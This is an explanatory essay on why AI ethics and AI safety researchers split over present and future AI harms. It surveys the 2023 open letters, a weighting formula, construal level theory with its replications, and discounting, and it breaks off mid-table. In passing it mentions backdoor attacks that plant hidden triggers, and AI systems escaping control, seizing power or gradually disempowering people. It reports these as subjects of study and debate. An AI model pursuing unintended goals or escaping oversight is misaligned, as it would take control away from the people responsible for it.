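# Why experts split over near-term and long-term AI harms

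## Who disagrees about present and future AI harms, and about what

Artificial intelligence (AI) already harms some people, and many researchers expect far worse from AI that does not exist yet. Experts disagree about how much attention each kind of harm deserves. *Near-term harms*, such as biased decisions, loss of privacy and disinformation, come from AI systems already in use or about to be. *Long-term harms* are those researchers expect from AI much more capable than today's. The worst would be an *existential catastrophe*, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity does not recover.

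Two research communities study these concerns, though many people work in both. Researchers in *AI ethics* study the harms AI systems cause people and groups, such as discrimination and decisions nobody is accountable for. A typical worry is a hiring system that treats one racial group worse than another. Researchers in *AI safety* try to keep highly capable systems under control and away from people who would misuse them. A typical worry is a system that pursues goals its makers never intended and becomes too powerful for anyone to stop. These definitions follow *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study that sorts research papers by the meaning of "safety" now dominant among leading AI developers. Under that meaning, a paper on racial bias in a chatbot usually counts as ethics, though *Whose Safety?* concedes that this result partly follows from the definition.

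*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compares the vocabulary of the two literatures, and its results mostly fit this picture. Papers on AI ethics focus on bias, fairness, working conditions and the environment, while only papers on AI safety use words for catastrophic risk. But only the safety papers discuss technical bugs and backdoor attacks, in which someone plants a hidden trigger in a model. Existing systems have these faults, so the safety literature is not only about the future.

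### The quarrel of 2023

The disagreement became a public quarrel in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories, who eventually numbered 31,810, asked all AI laboratories for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. They feared propaganda and mass unemployment, as well as machines that might replace people or escape human control. The research they cited included a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, usually known as "Stochastic Parrots".

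Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), whose paper the letter had cited, responded within days in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks that identify AI-made media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They wrote that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way: companies exploit workers and take data on a massive scale, synthetic media reproduce oppression and endanger the supply of information, and power is becoming concentrated among a few people. They blamed longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the far future have great moral importance, and called it a dangerous ideology. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four authors, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege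 that some of us don't have."

The letter's signatories mentioned propaganda and asked for legal liability for harm that AI causes, so the charge that the letter addressed no present harm is overstated. But they didn't mention the workers who filter disturbing outputs or the artists who regard their work as stolen.

On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI. Goudarzi (2023), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reported more than 350 signatories. The press release also called it crucial to deal with harms people already feel.

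Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important. They argued that if the signatories believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centres at once.

In June 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, objected that people can worry about two things at once. They added that the editors lacked the expertise to dismiss the risk of catastrophe and could not have considered the consequences of being wrong. Both men had an institutional stake because they had directed Cambridge centres that study such risks.

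Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, sorted the critics' main objections to the two documents. Critics held that the risks are speculative, that the warnings divert attention from real harms, feed hype, and keep society from enjoying AI's benefits, and that companies use the warnings to avoid regulation. Only the first objection concerns the danger itself. The others concern the warnings' effects or people's motives for issuing them, and a critic could raise them without estimating how likely extinction is.

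### Four differences under one label

*Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) found that researchers were already using *near-term* and *long-term* for four different things before the 2023 quarrel, although the words suggest a dispute about time.

Researchers differ over which AI *capabilities* to focus on. Some study privacy loss from existing systems, others the control of machines at least as intelligent as people. They also differ over the timing of the *impacts*. Discrimination by today's algorithms does damage now, but it could also lead to inequality that lasts for generations. Some researchers want more *certainty* than others before taking up a problem. The computer scientist Andrew Ng compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, where nobody has set foot. Researchers also disagree about *extremity*, or how far to favour the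 largest harms. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford declared a "focus on extreme risks" in its research agenda, whereas other groups study harms of any size.

Each of these is a scale, and a researcher can be near the low end of one and the high end of another. Prunkl and Whittlestone say most of their own work is about the lasting effects of fairly ordinary AI, which neither "near-term" nor "long-term" describes well. They suggest that the trade-off between certainty and extremity may explain much of the divide between the communities, because anyone who wants to work on the largest harms may have to accept more speculative questions.

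Confusion over the labels has also led people to argue past each other. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had warned that superhuman AI could threaten humanity. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against him by citing a survey in which experts did not expect such AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out that Bostrom's argument never assumed an early date. Prunkl and Whittlestone read the exchange as a disagreement over whether work on the problem was important and feasible yet.

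Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, proposes that researchers stop using the term "long-term", which is an odd label for something many experts think may happen this decade. In 2020, the most ambitious forecast of the time, by Ajeya Cotra, gave a median date for transformative AI about three decades away. By mid-2024, many estimates had fallen below ten years, and they were shortest in and around the leading AI companies.

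Häggström, a mathematician who sympathizes mainly with AI safety, also draws a tactical lesson: those who fear extinction should say that everyone now alive could die within years, rather than invoke people who might live thousands of years from now. Many experts do not share these short forecasts. But someone who does can fear extinction without any special concern for the far future, so longtermism cannot fully explain the fear.

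The other labels are hardly better. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, note that "near-term" is inaccurate because bias will be around for the foreseeable future, and that the word can make people who work on bias sound short-sighted. "Ethics" and "safety" overlap, since longtermism is itself an ethical position and a person wrongly identified by a biased police system has a safety problem. The names are still in use, and *long-term harm* remains the usual term even when the harm is expected only years from now.

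### Researchers who reject the division

Some researchers object to the divide itself, not only to its labels. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, called it a mistake. They argued that policies and collaborations made now could strongly affect how advanced AI turns out, so anyone worried about advanced AI has reason to follow present problems. They also thought researchers on present problems could use the other side's forecasting and contingency planning. Brauner and Chan, writing from within AI safety, made a similar case in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, published in *TIME*, that dealing with current problems could help prevent extinction. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the gap*, looked for a way to cooperate on policy without first resolving the theoretical disagreements. Audits of algorithms are one measure that people might support for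 different reasons.

Bristow and colleagues go further and call the two camps a false binary. Views on AI vary along many axes, and the political left and right each include people who take uncontrollable AI seriously and people who do not. The debate was heated enough that the three authors withheld some references to protect individuals. But they describe the likelihood of AI escaping control as arguably one of the root differences. Safety researchers generally think it will become possible to build agents that nobody can control, while ethics researchers consider the probability negligible for the foreseeable future. Bristow and colleagues also find a difference in values, between protecting the greatest number of people, including future generations, and attending to those who now carry the heaviest burdens. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025)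 measures research silos, which show that the communities are also real as social groups.

Others go further and think near-term harms could themselves lead to an existential catastrophe. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) borrow the idea of a *risk factor*, which makes a catastrophe more likely or harder to respond to without being the catastrophe itself. War between great powers is the usual example, since it could push states towards using nuclear or biological weapons. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that existing AI can also be a risk factor, for instance by contributing to an arms race between states. The Future of Life Institute cited the paper in its pause letter.

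*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) offers an alternative to the usual story, in which a *decisive* event such as a takeover by superintelligent AI destroys humanity. On the *accumulative* hypothesis, smaller disruptions weaken society over time until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Fake media have nearly ended rational public debate, surveillance has worn away trust, household devices have become openings for attackers, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Civilization survives all of this, but then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out three continents. Already unstable markets crash, disinformation hampers any common response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

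One objection is that civilizations have collapsed before, and humanity survived and recovered. Kasirzadeh answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted it. This answers only part of the objection, because the pandemic showed how fast a shock can spread but not that a collapse would be permanent, which the hypothesis also requires. The scenario is a thought experiment with no probability attached, and Kasirzadeh calls for simulations to test the reasoning behind it.

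Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could gradually lose influence over the systems that run society without a sudden leap in AI capabilities or an openly hostile machine. Such accounts still involve some forecasting. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues, points out that both accounts assume AI will keep progressing without interruption. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen assume less about future progress because their pathways start from AI that already exists.

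If any of these accounts is right, some present harms deserve more weight than they seem to when considered separately. Hinton told CNN in 2023 that the concerns of Timnit Gebru, first author of the reply to the pause letter, were not "existentially serious", but some of them could be if the accumulative hypothesis is right.

### A formula for comparing harms

Since one pair of labels covers so many differences, it helps to write the differences down separately. The weight that an expert gives a harm can be put as a product of four terms:

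**weight of a harm = probability × size × weight for time × weight for who is harmed**

Ordinary risk management is based on probability and size. In an illustrative chart, Sætra and Danaher give human extinction through runaway AI a low likelihood and a very high impact, and bias an extremely high likelihood and a lower impact. The two weights express values. The weight for time is below 1 if a person cares less about a harm because it comes later. The weight for who is harmed is above 1 for groups with a special claim, such as the worst off, and 0 for future people if someone thinks they do not count.

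To see how the terms interact, suppose that biased decisions in one country's public services are certain and cause harm of size 1, and that an existential catastrophe would cause harm of size 1,000.

| | Biased decisions | Catastrophe | Greater weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 | 0.01 × 1,000 × 1 × 1 = 10 | Catastrophe |
| Expert B | 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 | 0.0001 × 1,000 × 1 × 1 = 0.1 | Biased decisions |
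| Expert C | 1 × 1 × 1 × 6 = 6 | 0.01 × 1,000 × 0.5 × 1 = 5 | Biased decisions |

B and C might sign the same open letter, but they disagree with A for different reasons. B thinks a catastrophe is a hundred times less likely than A does, and A and B could argue about that with evidence. C accepts A's probability but gives half the weight to harm that comes later and six times the usual weight to harm that falls on disadvantaged people, so A and C would have to argue about values.

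The formula is crude. It treats harms as separate, so if a present harm makes a catastrophe more likely, the added risk has to be included in that harm's total. It also measures how much a harm matters but not whether anyone can do something about it, which was part of Ng's point about Mars. Some critics would refuse to put numbers into it at all because, as Sætra and Danaher observe, they see quantifying risk as a political act that favours certain perspectives over others.

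Even so, it separates four explanations that people give for the split. Experts may have different *evidence standards*, meaning the kind and amount of evidence they require before they believe a claim or act on it. This would change the probability, since someone who wants observed cases will give a low probability to a catastrophe that has never happened. Different *values* would change the weights for time and for who is harmed. *Framing*, the way a person pictures a harm, could affect any of the terms, since a remote and abstract danger might seem less likely, smaller, or less important. Membership of a *community* could affect all four terms, because colleagues influence which evidence a researcher sees and which victims they think of first.

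## The claim that people think differently about distant things

One explanation for the split is that experts picture remote harms differently from close ones, and therefore weigh them differently even when they have read the same evidence. People who argue this usually rely on *construal level theory*, which the psychologists Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope introduced in 1998. According to the theory, people construe, or mentally picture, things more abstractly the more distant those things feel. Researchers have published hundreds of experiments on the theory, but most of the recent large attempts to repeat them have failed. The theory also compares how people picture near and far things, so it is hard to see how it could explain why experts disagree about the same thing.

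### Four distances and two ways of thinking

*Psychological distance* is how far away something feels from oneself. Liberman and Trope distinguish distance in time, space, social closeness and likelihood. Next year is more distant than tomorrow, a stranger more distant than a friend, and an event with a 5% chance of happening more distant than one with a 95% chance. Liberman and Trope treat all four as forms of one underlying distance, so each should affect thought in the same way, and something distant in one way should tend to feel distant in the others.

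*Temporal Construal* (Trope and Liberman, 2003) distinguishes an abstract picture of an event, made up of a few features that convey its essence, from a concrete picture, which includes incidental details. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a friend's wedding. A year ahead, a guest thinks of well-dressed people celebrating a couple's love, but by the day before, the guest is wondering what to wear and how to get to the venue.

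Every action has a purpose and a set of steps, so people can think about why they would do it or how. The theory predicts that as an action becomes more distant, people will think more about why and less about how. It also predicts that they will care more about *desirability*, or how good the outcome would be, and less about *feasibility*, or how hard it is to achieve. In an example Liberman and Trope described in *Science* in 2008, the further off a guest lecture was, the more its appeal depended on how interesting it would be and the less on whether the time was convenient.

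People have a sensible reason to think about distant things in general terms. *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a 2026 commentary defending the theory, points out that abstract features change less over distance. A wedding guest can't know a year ahead which trains will be running, but the reason for going will probably be the same. So a person who pictures advanced AI only in general terms is not necessarily making a mistake, because nobody knows the details yet.

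Abstract thinking could still lead to errors, particularly overconfidence. In the experiments in *Predicting the near and distant future*, participants predicted how well they would do on tests. When the tests were further away, they ignored the question format and relied on what they thought they knew about the subject. People were more confident about the distant future than the near future when the outcome seemed to follow from this kind of abstract information.

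The theory therefore claims that distance makes people think more abstractly, and that abstract thinking then changes their predictions, preferences and choices. An explanation of the AI dispute based on distance needs both claims to be true.

### The original experiment

Liberman and Trope's first study, published in 1998, tested the link between distance and abstraction with a questionnaire called the *Behavior Identification Form*. It lists 25 everyday activities and offers two descriptions of each, one concrete and one abstract. For "locking a door", the choices are "putting a key in the lock" and "securing the house". A participant's score is the number of abstract descriptions they choose.

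The study had 32 participants and used 19 of the activities, leaving out some that suited the participants poorly, such as joining the army. One group imagined doing these things tomorrow and the other imagined doing them next year. The "next year" group chose more abstract descriptions, and the two groups' averages differed by 0.92 standard deviations (an effect size, or *d*, of 0.92). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the "next year" group scored above about 82% of the "tomorrow" group.

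Fujita and colleagues found a similar result for space in 2006. They asked 68 students in New York to imagine moving into an apartment either just outside the city or about 3,000 miles away, near Los Angeles. Students who imagined the distant apartment chose more abstract descriptions of what they would do there, with an effect of 0.55.

Both studies were about painting rooms and paying rent, and neither measured what people feared or how likely they thought anything was. Anyone who applies them to AI has to assume that experts' judgements about catastrophe work in the same way.

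### Near and far thinking

The economist Robin Hanson applied the theory to beliefs about the future in a blog post, *Abstract/Distant Future Bias* (2008). He divided thought into *near* and *far* modes. Near thinking is about the self and the present, real local events, messy details and safe, practical actions. Far thinking is about other people and other times, hypothetical global events, broad trends and core values, and it involves bolder risks and more confident predictions. Thinking of one feature of either mode tends to bring that mode's other features to mind.

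But the distant future will be as full of detail and local variety as the present, even though people picture it in outline. Hanson concluded that people will be too confident about the far future, trust trends and theories too much, and neglect whether their plans are feasible. They will be inclined to expect "a theory-predicted global conflict with an alien united them". The post does not mention AI, but the description is close to how a critic might describe fears of a machine takeover. Hanson added that a bias towards seeing the future in a certain way does not prove that view wrong. *Near Far Thinking*, an entry on the AI safety site Alignment Forum, reproduces both lists.

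In *Far is Overconfident*, Hanson connected far thinking with the *illusion of explanatory depth*, people's tendency to think they understand how something works until they try to explain it. Most people know that a zip's teeth interlock, but few can explain how. Hanson quoted six studies in which abstract thinking made this illusion stronger. In one, people who had just written about why they do everyday things, such as getting dressed, overestimated their understanding more than people who had written about how they do them. In another, voters overestimated how well they understood their favourite presidential candidate's policies, and those who thought more abstractly did so more.

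Hanson also used the theory to explain why disagreements persist. In his account, people see their own reasons in detail but other people's only in outline. For example, an educated person who argues for the value of education with a less educated person can easily believe that the other person is disparaging education because they lack it. The educated person finds it harder to believe that they are praising education just because they have it, since they can see all their own detailed reasons and few of the other person's.

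*Disagreement Is Far*, another of Hanson's posts, describes an experiment with Americans recruited online. One group gave reasons for their views on disputed policies, such as sanctions on Iran. The other explained, step by step, how their favoured policy would produce its effects. People who gave reasons stayed as convinced as before, while people who explained the steps softened their views and rated their own understanding lower. Hanson took this as evidence that far thinking causes disagreement, because asking people why prompts far thinking and asking them how prompts near thinking.

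### The case for applying it to AI

The best argument for this explanation would apply it to both camps. An AI ethics researcher who studies a hiring system may know the company that uses it, some of the applicants it rejected, and the law under which those applicants could sue. These things are near, and they raise practical questions about how the system failed and how to fix it. Extinction caused by AI is more distant because it lies in the future, depends on machines that nobody has built, and would kill billions of strangers. The researcher pictures it only vaguely, finds nothing to investigate, and dismisses it as speculation.

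A safety researcher thinking about the same catastrophe might make the opposite mistake. They might reason from general principles about goals and intelligence to a simple story in which a sufficiently capable system takes control, and overlook details that could interrupt it, such as engineering failures, regulation or companies' own interests. With humanity at stake, they might also worry less about feasibility, since even a slim chance of success seems worth taking, and see a biased hiring system as incidental.

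If Hanson is right about disagreement, each researcher would misjudge the other. Critics who attribute the fear of extinction to longtermism replace a detailed set of reasons with a simple motive, and so do people who dismiss researchers on bias as short-sighted. This would also explain why exchanging papers has not settled the dispute, since readers cannot tell from an argument how its author pictures the problem.

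The claim that people think differently about distant things may be partly true of some people, but it doesn't easily explain why the two researchers disagree, since both are thinking about the same catastrophe.

### A shared bias does not divide people

Construal level theory holds that people think about distant things more abstractly than near ones. If this is true of people in general, a catastrophe decades away should seem abstract to researchers in both camps.

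A bias shared by everyone could not create the gap between experts A and B in the earlier table. A gave the catastrophe a weight of 10 and B gave it 0.1, while both gave biased decisions a weight of 1. If remoteness made everyone halve the weight they gave a catastrophe, A's figure would fall to 5 and B's to 0.05. A would still put the catastrophe first, B would still put biased decisions first, and their weights for the catastrophe would still differ by a factor of 100. A shared bias could, however, shift the whole field towards present harms and change the mind of someone who was almost undecided.

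Psychological distance can explain the gap only if the same event feels closer to some experts than to others. It may well, since some expect transformative AI within a few years and others expect it much later or never. A researcher who discusses machine takeover with colleagues every day may also find it more real than someone who reads about it twice a year. But in these cases the experts' forecasts or colleagues account for the difference, and psychological distance is at most how these influences affect their judgement.

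This repair also contradicts the case above, which assumed that a catastrophe feels distant to safety researchers and that they therefore think about it in far mode. Far mode was supposed to explain their overconfidence. If a catastrophe feels close to them instead, the theory predicts that they will think about it concretely, with attention to detail and feasibility.

### Does distance cause disbelief, or the reverse?

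Since likelihood counts as a kind of distance, an expert who thinks extinction is very unlikely is distant from it by definition. This makes it hard to use distance to explain the disbelief. Suppose a survey found that ethics researchers feel more remote from an AI catastrophe than safety researchers do. The remoteness might have made them doubt the danger, or they might have examined the arguments, found them weak, and felt remote from the danger as a result. Both explanations are consistent with the survey result.

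A low probability makes an event feel distant. Calderon and colleagues asked people how close or distant it felt to have a 5% or 95% chance of having to help a friend move. The effect was 1.98, larger than for any other distance they tested. This is hardly surprising, because they asked how distant the chance felt "in terms of likelihood". But researchers surveying AI experts could easily get the same kind of result and mistake it for an explanation.

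Thinking about something in general terms may also make it seem more distant. Liberman and Trope reported that people who thought about why they would do something imagined doing it further in the future than people who thought about how. An expert who thinks about AI catastrophe in general terms might come to feel that it is remote, and perhaps unlikely. To test this, researchers would have to make the danger feel closer to experts without giving them new evidence about its probability, then see whether their estimates changed.

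Trautmann (2019), in *Distance from a distance*, identifies a more basic difficulty, which is that the same lottery can seem either distant or close. A 10% chance of winning $20 is also a 90% chance of winning nothing, so someone could picture it as an unlikely, distant win or a likely, close loss. By the same reasoning, a 10% chance of extinction is also a 90% chance of survival, and the theory gives no rule for deciding which of the two an expert has in mind.

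### Neglect or too much concern

People may neglect a remote catastrophe because it seems vague, improbable and somebody else's problem. Safety researchers could use this idea to explain why ethics researchers do not share their fears. But Hanson associated distance with global events, confident predictions and core values, which suggests that people will worry too much about a remote catastrophe. Ethics researchers could use that idea to explain safety researchers' fears. If the theory fits both neglect and excessive concern, observing either one does little to support it.

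Trautmann makes a similar complaint about the theory in general, that it does not specify how much distance is enough to produce an effect. An exam in two weeks is far off compared with one tomorrow, but close compared with one in two months. If an experiment finds no effect, a defender can always reply that the participants did not feel enough distance. Social distance is even less clear, because nobody has established whether a good friend seen once a year is closer than a colleague seen every day. Trautmann proposes that the theory's supporters agree on a standard check of whether an experiment has changed how abstractly people think. Results would count for or against the theory only if the experiment passed this check.

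Hanson's account of disagreement is loose in the same way. It has two versions, and in both people ignore their opponents, but the versions assign near and far thinking in opposite ways. In one, people's own reasons are near and detailed, while other people's are far and sketchy. In the other, which Hanson tentatively suggested in *Others' Views Are Detail*, people see their own values and reasons as large, central influences and other people's opinions as incidental detail, which makes their own reasons the far ones.

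A fair test would require a prediction made in advance, such as that safety researchers will describe their subject by its purpose and ethics researchers will describe theirs by its steps. It isn't obvious that they would. Safety papers cover technical bugs and backdoor attacks, which are concrete, while Gebru and her co-authors wrote about oppression and the concentration of power, which are abstract.

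### Failed replications

All of this assumes that distance makes people think more abstractly. The early experiments were too small to show this reliably. Liberman and Trope's study had 32 participants. If they were split into two equal groups, an observed effect had to exceed roughly 0.72 standard deviations to pass the usual test of statistical significance. A study of that size can therefore report only a large effect or none. If journals are also more likely to publish positive results, the published effects will tend to be too large.

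In a 2015 meta-analysis of the existing experiments, Soderberg and colleagues found a medium-sized effect of distance on abstraction and on the judgements that are supposed to follow from it. When they tried to correct for publication bias, the lower end of their range for abstraction was still 0.23. In 2024 Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same data with newer statistical methods and put the corrected effect on abstraction near zero. Calderon and colleagues, summarising this work, report that the literature contained far more positive results than such small studies should have produced.

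Meta-analysts have to make assumptions about the studies that nobody published, so repeating the experiments is a better test. The replications before 2025 had mixed results:

- **Likelihood.** Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2020) repeated two experiments in which people had thought more abstractly about unlikely events. The originals had 20 and 34 participants, and the replications had 115 and 120. Neither replication found the effect.
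- **Moral judgement.** Earlier experiments disagreed about whether people judge wrongdoing more harshly when it is distant. Žeželj and Jokić ran four larger studies for *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment* (2014). Distance in time had no systematic effect, but the result for social distance agreed with the original finding.
- **Distance perception.** Students in New York had expected a taxi ride of seven miles to cost less in Los Angeles than in New York, supposedly because a distance feels shorter once a person is already thinking of somewhere far away. Trautmann tried the same idea twice with students in the Dutch city of Tilburg. Both times they expected a ride in distant Groningen to cost slightly more than one in Tilburg, though the difference was small enough to be chance.

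*Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025) repeated 20 published studies, chosen at random to avoid favoring weak ones. The replications had 6,513 participants in total, two and a half times as many as the originals. Nineteen of the 20 studies failed to replicate. The average effect was a correlation below 0.10, or a *d* of about 0.2 at most.

Calderon and colleagues published the largest test in 2026. Between July 2023 and October 2024, 78 laboratories in 27 countries and regions ran four experiments with 11,775 participants, whose average age was 21.6. The teams repeated Liberman and Trope's study of time and Fujita and colleagues' study of space. They found no suitable original studies of social distance and likelihood, so they adapted those designs. All four experiments used the Behavior Identification Form.

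| Distance | What participants imagined | Original effect | Effect in the 78 laboratories (95% interval) | Effect on felt distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Activities tomorrow or next year | 0.92 | 0.08 (0.003 to 0.16) | 0.98 |
| Space | A new home near their own city or far away | 0.55 | 0.04 (−0.03 to 0.11) | 1.22 |
| Social | A person similar or dissimilar to themselves | none | −0.27 (−0.35 to −0.19) | 1.58 |
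| Likelihood | Helping a friend who had a 95% or 5% chance of moving | none | 0.03 (−0.05 to 0.11) | 1.98 |

A positive effect in the fourth column means that people thought more abstractly about distant things, as the theory predicts. Only the effect for time was positive and distinguishable from zero, and it was less than a tenth of the original. People who imagined next year chose an average of 9.41 abstract descriptions out of 19, compared with 9.09 for those who imagined tomorrow. An effect as large as the original would have been a difference of three to four descriptions. A researcher would need nearly 5,000 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect the laboratories found, whereas the typical earlier experiment had 70.

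For social distance, the result was the opposite of what the theory predicts. Participants chose more abstract descriptions for a person similar to them than for a dissimilar one. A woman of 24 in Britain, for example, might imagine either Hannah, who was 26 and shared her interests, or Paul, who was 44 and did not. But the abstract descriptions tend to sound nicer, and people seem to prefer nicer descriptions for those who resemble them. When Calderon and colleagues controlled for this, the effect almost disappeared, at 0.006. The same correction raised the effect of time to 0.12, the theory's best result in the project.

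These results are harder to explain away because the final column shows that people did feel the differences in distance. Next year felt much more distant than tomorrow, and a dissimilar person felt much more distant than a similar one, yet how abstractly people thought changed little or not at all.

### The reply from the theory's defenders

The commentary *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal* blames flaws in the replication rather than the theory. According to the commentary, many participants were inattentive, some were not native speakers of the language they answered in, and translations changed the meaning of the materials. Some scenarios were confusing, created too little distance, or mixed distance up with how pleasant a description was, and the checks on felt distance did not test the scenarios that participants had actually used. The commentary cites recent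 large studies in which researchers registered their plans in advance and did find an effect. It also presents a reanalysis of some of the project's data and a new replication, both of which show an effect of distance in time.

Calderon and colleagues' report bears on some of these objections. About 17% of participants could not correctly recall the distance they had been asked to imagine, but leaving them out made little difference to any of the effects. The effect of time stayed at 0.08, although its interval then just included zero. Results did not vary noticeably between countries or languages, which is some evidence against a translation problem, but this comparison does not separate out people who answered in a second language. Laboratories where participants felt a larger difference in distance did not find larger effects on abstraction.

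The criticism of the checks is fair. Calderon and colleagues gave each participant a check from an experiment that person had not taken part in, so that earlier answers would not influence it. The checks showed that "next year" feels further away than "tomorrow", but not that people told to imagine painting a room next year really pictured themselves doing it then.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories*, a second commentary, also raises concerns about measurement, and argues that researchers should revise theories as evidence accumulates instead of declaring them successes or failures. The Behavior Identification Form is a narrow measure because it distinguishes "why" from "how" but misses other kinds of abstraction, such as thinking in broad categories. Calderon and colleagues accept this, and cite research suggesting that a modified version may produce larger and more reliable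 effects of time. But of the five measures they had tried before the project, only this one worked as intended. When they directly asked people to imagine events in abstract or concrete terms, its scores changed by 1.42 standard deviations, so the questionnaire can detect abstract thinking when it occurs.

The two sides may disagree less about distance in time than their conclusions suggest. Both find some sign of an effect, and the corrected estimate of 0.12 supports the defenders' claim that it exists. But a real effect could still be too small to explain a bitter dispute between experts. No experiment described here tested AI researchers, whose training and knowledge of the subject could make the effect larger or smaller.

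### Abstraction without distance

The 78-laboratory study tested whether distance makes people think abstractly. It did not test whether abstract thinking changes their judgement, and parts of Hanson's argument depend only on that second link. The studies of explanatory depth and the experiment on policy views directly prompted people to think in abstract or concrete terms, without making anything feel further away. Those findings still need large replications, but they could hold even if distance does not make people think abstractly.

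If these findings hold up, they apply to both camps, largely regardless of when a harm is expected. A safety researcher may be sure that an AI system with the wrong goals would seize power, without being able to say how it would get money, computers or human help. An ethics researcher may be just as sure that audits would make hiring fairer, without having worked out who would do them, what data the auditors would see, or what would happen to a company that failed. Explaining the steps might make either of them less certain, as it did for the Americans who explained their favoured policies. It would not necessarily bring them closer together, since both could lose confidence and still disagree about which problem should come first.

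## Time discounting and whose harms count most

Experts may also split over AI harms because they hold different values, which enter the earlier formula as the weights for time and for who is harmed. Economists have studied the weight for time closely, and the differences they have found between experts are far too small to explain such a wide dispute. Disagreement about who matters, especially about whether it is a loss if future people never exist, could have a much larger effect.

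### Two things called discounting

*Temporal discounting* means giving a benefit or harm less weight the later it comes. Psychologists measure it in individuals by offering them choices, such as $100 now or $120 in a year. The simplest model is *exponential*, in which each year of delay takes away the same share of whatever value is left:

**value today = amount ÷ (1 + k)^t**

Here *t* is the delay in years and *k* is the person's yearly discount rate. Someone with a rate of 25% values $120 in a year at $96, so they would rather take $100 now. They also prefer $100 in ten years to $120 in eleven, because the extra ten years reduce the value of both sums by the same proportion.

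Real people often change their minds in this situation. They take the smaller sum when they can have it today, but when both payments are years away they are willing to wait for the larger one. A *hyperbolic* formula allows for this:

**value today = amount ÷ (1 + k × t)**

With *k* at 0.25, $120 in a year is again worth $96, and the person takes the $100. But $100 in ten years is worth about $29 today and $120 in eleven years is worth $32, so they would wait the extra year. Under this formula, value falls steeply at first and then levels off. A hyperbolic discounter may care a great deal whether something happens today or next year, but hardly at all whether it happens in 2060 or 2061.

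Both formulas describe how people discount their own rewards. The *social discount rate* is the yearly rate at which a public decision reduces the weight of future costs and benefits. Governments use it to decide, for example, whether a flood barrier is worth its price. Someone who can't save for a holiday may still think the state should give their grandchildren's welfare the same weight as their own, so a laboratory measure of researchers' impatience would be weak evidence of how they think society should weigh a catastrophe.

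### Why a society might discount

Economists often start from a rule that the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey published in 1928:

**r = δ + ηg**

Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting disentangled*, explain the terms as follows:

- **r** is the yearly return on a safe investment, such as a government bond.
- **δ** (delta) is the *rate of pure time preference*, or how much less a society cares about people's wellbeing each year merely because it comes later.
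- **g** is the yearly growth in what the average person consumes.
- **η** (eta) measures how fast extra money loses its value as people get richer. If η is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich. If η is 2, it is worth a quarter as much.

A society may discount the future for two reasons. It may be impatient (δ), or it may expect its descendants to be richer and to need the money less (ηg). With δ at 0.5%, η at 1 and g at 1.6%, the discount rate, δ + ηg, is 2.1% a year.

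The left-hand side reflects another reason to discount: money has other uses. Instead of spending $100 to prevent a harm a century from now, a government could invest it at 2% and have about $724 by then. The two sides are equal in an idealised economy with no uncertainty, but they can differ in practice, so governments have to choose which to use. The US Environmental Protection Agency has used market returns, and the British Treasury has used δ + ηg.

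Most of these reasons for discounting apply poorly to extinction. The investment argument works only if somebody is around to spend the $724. The wealth argument works for money, because an extra dollar matters less to a rich person, but a rich person who dies loses no less than a poor one. That leaves δ, and even δ sometimes includes a forecast. One economist told Drupp and colleagues that it should reflect catastrophic risk, at "0.2% or so" a year. In the formula for comparing harms, the chance that humanity dies out from some other cause first belongs under probability, so also including it in the weight for time would count it twice.

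### What economists and philosophers recommend

In 2014 Drupp and colleagues wrote to 627 economists who had published on discounting in leading journals. They asked about public projects whose effects would last more than 100 years, and analysed 197 replies, 185 of which included numbers.

Critics have long complained that economists have no special knowledge of ethics. In a 2022 working paper, *Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational Discount Rate*, Nesje, Drupp and colleagues therefore put the same questions to 46 philosophers who had written on the subject. Twenty-nine replied, but only 15 gave any numbers, and some questions got as few as 10 answers.

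| | Economists, median (mean) | Economists, range | Philosophers, median (mean) |
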